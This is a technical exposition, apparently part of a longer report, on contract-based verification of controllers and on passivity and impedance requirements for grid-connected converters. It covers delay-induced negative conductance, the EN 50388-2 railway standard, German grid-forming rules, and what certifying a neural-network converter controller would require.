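Every update to a controller's weights needs a new proof, because the old proof covers only the old weights. If the new version satisfies the old contract, or one that refines it, the owners of the other subsystems don't have to do anything, which Saoud and colleagues list as an advantage of contract-based design. If the new version needs a narrower assumption, the old contract no longer holds, and someone has to check again that the new contract is compatible with the other subsystems. The contract should therefore identify the exact software version, for instance by a cryptographic fingerprint that the buyer can compare with the installed copy.

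Installing new weights can also break a contract. If the internal state is not zero, the output can jump, as in online learning, and the jump may exceed the counterpart's assumed limit. The supplier has to specify a safe state for installation or limit the jump.

### When an assumption fails in operation

A contract guarantees nothing once its assumption has failed. Saoud and colleagues define satisfaction moment by moment, so a monitor at the port can record when the violation occurred and often which side failed first, although in the square-root loop both outputs leave zero at the same time.

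Whether a contract guarantees recovery from a fault depends on its type. Suppose the lag $dx/dt=-x+0.8\,u$ has the contract $|x|\le0.8$ for $|u|\le1$, and a fault raises the input to 5 for 0.1 time units. The state rises from 0.8 to about 1.1 and then falls back towards 0.8. The fixed contract doesn't guarantee this return, because the fault violated its assumption. An ISS estimate does, although its bound of 4.8 on the state during the fault is crude.

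In a loop, the output of 1.1 may in turn violate the other subsystem's assumption, and then neither fixed contract applies. A parametric family of contracts still proves recovery if it covers the larger signals. *Contracts of Reactivity*, by Phan-Minh and Murray, instead builds the reaction to failures into the contract itself. Solvers have often checked a neural controller's guarantee only over a limited range of inputs, so the supplier should publish that range and specify a fallback, such as a simpler certified controller, for inputs outside it.

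## Passivity and impedance rules for grid converters

Some railways and grid operators already let a device connect only if it is passive over a stated range of frequencies, and they leave the control software to the vendor.

### Converters and their admittance

A converter links a solar plant, a battery or a motor to an alternating-current grid. Its electronic switches chop a direct voltage into pulses thousands of times per second, and a filter smooths the pulses into a sine wave. Software sets the width of each pulse, so it largely determines how the converter reacts when the grid voltage changes. Vendors keep this software secret, so Ali, Nguyen and colleagues argue in *Assessing Passivity and Voltage-Stiffness of Grid-Forming Inverters via Black-Box Impedance* that stability tests have to treat the converter as a black box.

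The port consists of the voltage and current at the converter's terminals. Adding a small sine wave of frequency $\omega$ to the normal voltage adds a small sine wave to the current. The ratio of the current wave to the voltage wave is the input admittance $Y(j\omega)$, whose inverse is the impedance and whose real part is the conductance. The converter absorbs an average power of $\tfrac12\,\mathrm{Re}\,Y(j\omega)\,|V|^2$ from a voltage wave of amplitude $|V|$, so a converter with negative conductance at some frequency feeds energy into any disturbance at that frequency.

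An impedance scan measures this ratio without access to the software. The tester adds a voltage wave at one frequency, records the current, and moves on to the next frequency.

### Why passive converters keep a grid stable

Suppose a grid connects $n$ converters with admittances $Y_1,\dots,Y_n$, and an oscillation of frequency $\omega$ persists with no outside source. Let $V_k$ be its complex amplitude at converter $k$. By Kirchhoff's current law, the current into the converter, $Y_kV_k$, and the current into the grid at the same point sum to zero. Multiplying each of these sums by the conjugate of $V_k$, adding them up and taking the real part gives

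$$\mathrm{Re}\big(V^HY_gV\big)+\sum_{k=1}^n\mathrm{Re}(Y_k)\,|V_k|^2=0 ,$$

where $V$ lists the amplitudes, $V^H$ is its conjugate transpose and $Y_g$ is the admittance matrix of the grid. The first term is twice the power that the grid absorbs, which is never negative if the grid is passive. If no converter has negative conductance at $\omega$, every term has to be zero, and this is impossible as long as the oscillation meets any resistance.

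The same equation, with $j\omega$ replaced by a complex number $s$ with positive real part, also rules out growing oscillations. If each converter is stable when connected to an ideal voltage source and its conductance is non-negative at every frequency, then its $\mathrm{Re}\,Y(s)$ is non-negative for all such $s$. The grid is therefore stable for small signals, whatever its layout and however many converters it has.

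For a three-phase converter, engineers describe the voltage and current in a frame that rotates with the grid voltage. The d component lies along the voltage and the q component is perpendicular to it, so the admittance $Y$ is a two-by-two matrix. The converter is passive if $Y+Y^H$ has no negative eigenvalue at any frequency. Cross-coupling can cause a shortage of passivity even when the diagonal entries are positive, as it did in the earlier two-channel controller. Coupling terms such as 1 and $-1$ don't affect passivity, because they cancel in $Y+Y^H$.

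### Delay at high frequencies

Harnefors, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Passivity-Based Stability Assessment of Grid-Connected VSCs*, show how real converters lose passivity. The fastest part of the software is usually a current controller. It changes the converter's voltage in proportion to the current error, with some gain $K$, and so imitates a resistor. With a filter inductance $L$ and a total delay $T_d$ for computing and producing the pulses, the impedance is approximately

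$$Z(j\omega)=j\omega L+K e^{-j\omega T_d},\qquad \mathrm{Re}\,Z(j\omega)=K\cos(\omega T_d).$$

The conductance has the same sign as $\mathrm{Re}\,Z$, so it turns negative at the frequency $1/(4T_d)$. The delay $T_d$ depends on how the software schedules its measurements. The following limits are for a controller that samples 10,000 times per second.

| Total delay | Delay in milliseconds | Conductance turns negative at |
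|---|---|---|
| 1.5 samples | 0.15 | 1.67 kHz |
| 1 sample | 0.10 | 2.5 kHz |
| 0.5 samples | 0.05 | 5 kHz, half the sampling frequency |

Harnefors and colleagues calculated their admittances from models and also ran one laboratory test. The converter had a filter resonance at 2.1 kHz and was stable with a delay of one sample. When they shifted the moment of sampling so that the delay rose to 1.5 samples, the resonance lay in the negative region and the current began to oscillate with growing amplitude.

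The filter's own resistance $R$ does little to make the converter passive. *Passivation of Current-Controlled Grid-Connected VSCs Using Passivity Indices* (Hans, Schumacher and colleagues, 2019) derives the condition $R+K\cos(\omega T_d)\ge0$ for a simple current controller with gain $K$ and delay $T_d$. The paper's test converter has a 3 mH filter with a resistance of 0.2 Ω, and the highest commonly recommended gain for it is about 19 Ω. With a delay of 0.15 milliseconds, the cosine reaches $-1$ at 3.3 kHz, so passivity would require 19 Ω of physical resistance. At a current of 10 A, this resistance would waste 1.9 kW per phase. Designers instead shorten the delay or add the measured grid voltage to the controller's output through a filter. Harnefors and colleagues cite a scheme of the second type that removes the negative region up to half the sampling frequency.

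Many current controllers also contain narrow resonators that suppress particular harmonics, such as the fifth and seventh. Each resonator can create its own narrow band of negative conductance unless the designer advances its phase to compensate for the delay.

### Synchronization and power control at low frequencies

Two slower loops cause problems at low frequencies. The first, a phase-locked loop, tracks the angle of the grid voltage and keeps the current aligned with it. The second holds the DC voltage constant by matching the power at the terminals to the power on the DC side.

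For changes much slower than both loops, the admittance follows from what they hold constant. Let $v_0$ be the normal voltage and $i_0$ the normal current, positive when the converter draws power, and assume that the current is in phase with the voltage. Constant power means that the current falls when the voltage rises, so $\Delta i_d=-(i_0/v_0)\,\Delta v_d$. If the voltage vector turns by a small angle $\Delta v_q/v_0$, the current turns with it, so $\Delta i_q=(i_0/v_0)\,\Delta v_q$. Together these give

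$$Y=\frac{i_0}{v_0}\begin{pmatrix}-1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

One of the two entries is negative whenever the converter transfers power. The power control makes the first entry negative for a load, and the phase-locked loop makes the second negative for a generator. Tuning can shrink the frequency range in which this happens but can't remove it. For a battery's converter, the first entry is negative while charging and the second while discharging.

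Harnefors and colleagues simulated a converter generating at 90 per cent of its rated power, with a deliberately fast phase-locked loop (100 Hz bandwidth). It went into sustained oscillation when the grid had a resonance at 1.38 times the grid frequency, which is 69 Hz in a 50 Hz grid. A converter drawing the same power, with a fast direct-voltage controller, did the same at 67 Hz. The researchers recommend making neither loop faster than necessary and running the current controller in a stationary frame, which reduces the phase-locked loop's influence.

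They judge passivity by what amounts to the average of the two diagonal entries, and note that the effect of the power flow cancels when the two loops have equal settings. In the matrix above, the average is zero, but one entry is still negative. They justify the simplification for a single converter on a balanced grid, and recommend the full matrix for unbalanced grids and for several converters.

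### What a limited frequency range can prove

Conventional generators aren't passive at low frequencies either, as Ali and colleagues point out, so no large grid meets the condition at every frequency. A rule that covers only some frequencies is still useful. A stable grid that changes gradually until it becomes unstable must pass through a state in which some oscillation neither grows nor decays. The power balance above rules out such an oscillation at any frequency where all the converters and the grid are passive and something absorbs power, so the operator only has to check the remaining frequencies.

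### Comparison with the Nyquist test

If the operator knows the grid's impedance $Z_g$ at the converter's terminals, the Nyquist test determines exactly whether the connection is stable for small signals. When the converter and the grid are each stable separately, the connection is unstable if and only if the curve of $Y(j\omega)Z_g(j\omega)$ encircles the point $-1$, where $Y$ is the converter's admittance. For three-phase systems, the curves traced by the eigenvalues of the matrix product replace the single curve. Both $Y$ and $Z_g$ can be obtained from scans.

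This test can accept a converter that is not passive. Suppose that at a resonance, the grid's conductance is 0.03 siemens and the converter's is $-0.01$ siemens. The total is positive, so the oscillation dies out. If loads disconnect and the grid's conductance falls to 0.005 siemens, the total becomes negative and the oscillation grows. The earlier test result then no longer applies, even though the converter hasn't changed.

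Ali and colleagues simulated three grid-forming converters. A grid-forming converter acts as a voltage source behind an impedance, much like a conventional generator, whereas most existing converters follow the grid's voltage and control their current. Grid strength is measured by the short-circuit ratio, which is roughly the maximum fault power the grid can deliver at the converter's terminals divided by the converter's rated power. One design was stable at a ratio of 15 but began to oscillate at 4 Hz when the ratio rose to 20. The other two remained stable, but a passivity test over all frequencies would have rejected all three designs because none was passive at low frequencies.

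The Nyquist test is harder to carry out with many converters because the grid impedance at each converter includes the impedances of all the others. Someone has to collect all the scans and repeat the calculation whenever a device joins, a line opens or the power flow changes. The passivity rule requires only a test of the new device.

### The railway standard

Harnefors and colleagues trace the first known case of a converter destabilizing a grid's harmonic resonance to the Swiss railway network in 1995. By 2016 several European railways required new and refitted trains to have non-negative conductance, typically above the fifth harmonic (250 Hz on a 50 Hz railway and about 83 Hz on a 16.7 Hz one).

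The current European standard is EN 50388-2, published by the standards body CENELEC as *Fixed installations and rolling stock for railway applications* (2025). It defines a limit frequency $f_L$. The lowest resonance of the power supply must lie above $f_L$, and every controlled element must be passive at all frequencies above $f_L$. Together, these requirements keep the supply's resonances out of the range where trains may have negative conductance.

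The manufacturer has to measure the input admittance of most controlled elements. In specified cases, a simulation or a declaration of conformity is enough. In a separate test for low-frequency stability, the applicant demonstrates stable operation in predefined scenarios, including several identical trains at one location.

National standards bodies had to adopt the standard by 31 March 2026 and have until 31 March 2028 to withdraw conflicting ones. It covers alternating-current railways but not public three-phase grids, and it doesn't apply to equipment already in service. Applicants may also use an alternative acceptance process in the first part of the standard, so the passivity test is not the only accepted route.

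### Rules for public grids

Germany has a binding passivity rule for one group of converters. Since January 2026, VDE FNN's *Technical requirements for grid-forming capabilities including provision of inertia* (2026) has set the conditions for units that want to sell inertia, the ability to resist sudden frequency changes, to the transmission operators. A grid-forming converter in this market has to meet three conditions on its response to small signals:

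- It is passive from 100 Hz to 2.5 kHz.
- It damps oscillations between 3 and 50 Hz, measured in the rotating frame.
- Its effective impedance is at most 0.27 per unit, or 0.35 with its transformer, where 1 per unit is the rated voltage divided by the rated current. Converted older plants and some wind generators have different limits.

The third condition makes the converter respond strongly to voltage changes, so a vendor can't make it passive simply by adding a large impedance. The first condition is also demanding. A simple current controller without extra damping stays passive up to 2.5 kHz only if its total delay is at most 0.1 milliseconds. With the common delay of 1.5 samples, the controller must sample at least 15,000 times per second.

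The manufacturer proves passivity with a declaration based on an impedance scan in steps of at most 5 Hz. The scan may use the real unit, its main components, or a simulation that contains the real control algorithms. The manufacturer must vary the voltage, power and control mode if they change the impedance by more than 15 per cent at any frequency. The certifier checks that the real part of the impedance is positive and that the method is comprehensible and justified. The certifier doesn't have to repeat the scan, so a buyer relies more on the manufacturer's declaration than under the railway standard.

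The declaration gives separate values for the positive and negative sequences, which are voltages rotating with the grid and against it. Checking these values separately is weaker than checking the matrix condition because it leaves out the coupling between the sequences. The difference between the two checks should be small above 100 Hz if the slow outer loops cause most of the coupling.

The German TSOs' earlier *4-TSO Paper on Requirements for Grid-Forming Converters* (2022) went further, listing passive behaviour at all frequencies other than 50 Hz among the mandatory capabilities. It is a non-binding position paper written to influence the revision of European and German connection rules.

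According to Giner and Schaupp's *Technical Group on Grid Forming Capability (TG GFC)* (2025), the draft of the next European connection code, NC RfG 2.0, requires new generating modules to behave, within their limits, like a voltage source behind an internal impedance. A small impedance makes a converter respond strongly to voltage changes but doesn't imply passivity.

Britain added provisions for grid-forming technology to its Grid Code in 2022. In 2024 the regulator approved a change that removed a restriction on virtual impedance, meaning impedance imitated by software. The system operator, NESO, publishes guidance notes on the required studies and tests, but the Grid Code contains the rules.

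Ali and colleagues cite specifications from the operator AEMO for Australia, and from the reliability organization NERC and the research consortium UNIFI for the United States. They find that most operators' requirements centre on a nearly constant internal voltage behind an impedance. They cite the German operators' paper as an example of a proposal that would mandate passivity.

### The case for tolerating a shortage

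Rizo, de Lopez and colleagues (PCIM, 2024) argue in *Relaxed Robust Control with Pragmatic Shortage of Passivity* that converter passivity is sufficient for stability but not necessary. They report that passive designs tend to have high fault currents and settle more slowly. They instead rely on the damping that transmission lines already provide, and tune the inner controller against a less strict stability index.

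The idea resembles Hans and colleagues' condition for the filter. If the real part of a converter's impedance falls to $-0.3$ Ω, and every path from it into the grid has a resistance of at least 0.4 Ω, the combined impedance of the converter and the path has a positive real part. But if the operator builds an identical line in parallel with a 0.4 Ω path, the resistance falls to 0.2 Ω, which is too small to offset the $-0.3$ Ω. A rule that allows a negative real part therefore depends on a minimum grid resistance, which the operator has to maintain as the grid grows.

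Real grids are a much narrower class than the passive systems covered by the converse theorems, so Rizo and colleagues' objection is sound. The practical difficulty is finding a lower limit on the grid's damping that will hold for decades.

### How vendors' designs differ

Operators ask for a constant internal voltage behind an impedance but, as Ali and colleagues observe, don't define where this voltage is, so vendors have chosen different designs. Ali and colleagues modelled three of these designs for a 1 MVA converter, compared the models with simulated scans from 0.1 to 1,000 Hz, and then changed one setting in each to increase its passivity.

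| Voltage control | Where it appears | Above a short-circuit ratio of 20 | Change to increase passivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| direct regulation of the terminal voltage | early designs | unstable | inertia constant from 5 to 10 s |
| virtual impedance | generic model developed with Tesla, SMA and GE Vernova | stable | virtual resistance from 0 to 0.05 per unit |
| virtual admittance | Siemens, with a similar concept at Hitachi | stable | voltage feedforward switched off |

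The virtual-admittance design was passive over the widest range but held its voltage least firmly. Within 15 milliseconds of a 2 per cent drop in the grid voltage, all three designs supplied reactive power, which supports the voltage. The virtual-admittance design supplied much less than the others in the first cycle, and only the direct design brought the voltage back to its normal value. Switching off the voltage feedforward also weakens the current control and limits the converter's ability to protect itself from high currents, which is consistent with Rizo and colleagues' warning about fault currents.

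Better tuning can reduce the conflict. *Automatic tuning of grid forming controls considering passivity and dynamic performance*, by Avdiaj, Rossini and Beerten, starts from a passive design with an effective impedance of 0.375 per unit. Lowering only the virtual impedance to 0.25 made the inner loops non-passive at some frequencies. A numerical search over nine settings then found a design with the same impedance of 0.25 and inner loops that were passive up to 2.5 kHz. When the voltage dropped by 5 per cent, the calculated reactive current rose by about 0.2 per unit, as expected from the target impedance.

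In a simulation of the complete converter, the retuned design was no longer passive at low frequencies, which Avdiaj and colleagues attribute to the outer loops. The search also checks passivity only at discrete frequencies, so it can miss a narrow violation between them.

### Operating points, current limits and faults

A converter's admittance is a linear approximation at one operating point, so a scan at half power doesn't prove passivity at full power, and a scan taken while a battery is charging doesn't prove passivity while it is discharging.

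The linear description fails during a short circuit because the voltage changes too much and the converter soon reaches its current limit, where it behaves differently. The German guideline allows deviations from the normal impedance in this state, and permits a clipped, distorted current for up to 40 milliseconds after a voltage jump. A converter can pass the passivity test and still lose synchronism after a fault, and the guideline has separate tests for faults.

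Frequencies above half the sampling frequency also need care, because sampling makes them appear to the controller as lower frequencies. Hans and colleagues leave this effect out of their analysis, but cite work that recommends non-negative conductance at these frequencies as well.

### What a learned controller would have to show

The German passivity test applies to the impedance at the terminals regardless of the control method, so a neural controller would have to pass it too. The scan from 100 Hz to 2.5 kHz covers 481 frequencies. Repeating it for every combination of two sequences and three values each of voltage, active power and reactive power takes about 26,000 measurements, or a little over seven hours at one second each.

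It is harder to tell whether the chosen operating points are enough. A conventional controller's admittance usually changes smoothly with power and voltage. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, and a small test wave measures only the piece at the current operating point. A neighboring piece that begins just outside the tested range can have negative conductance. The manufacturer could use the network's weights to calculate the admittance of every piece the converter can reach, but an outside tester doesn't have them.

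New weights would also require a new scan. Manufacturers could limit this work by keeping a conventional current controller and letting the neural network adjust only slow set-points. If the network's bandwidth is well below 100 Hz, it has little effect on the admittance in the harmonic range. The manufacturer would still have to show that the converter damps oscillations between 3 and 50 Hz, where a slow learned loop can do the most harm.
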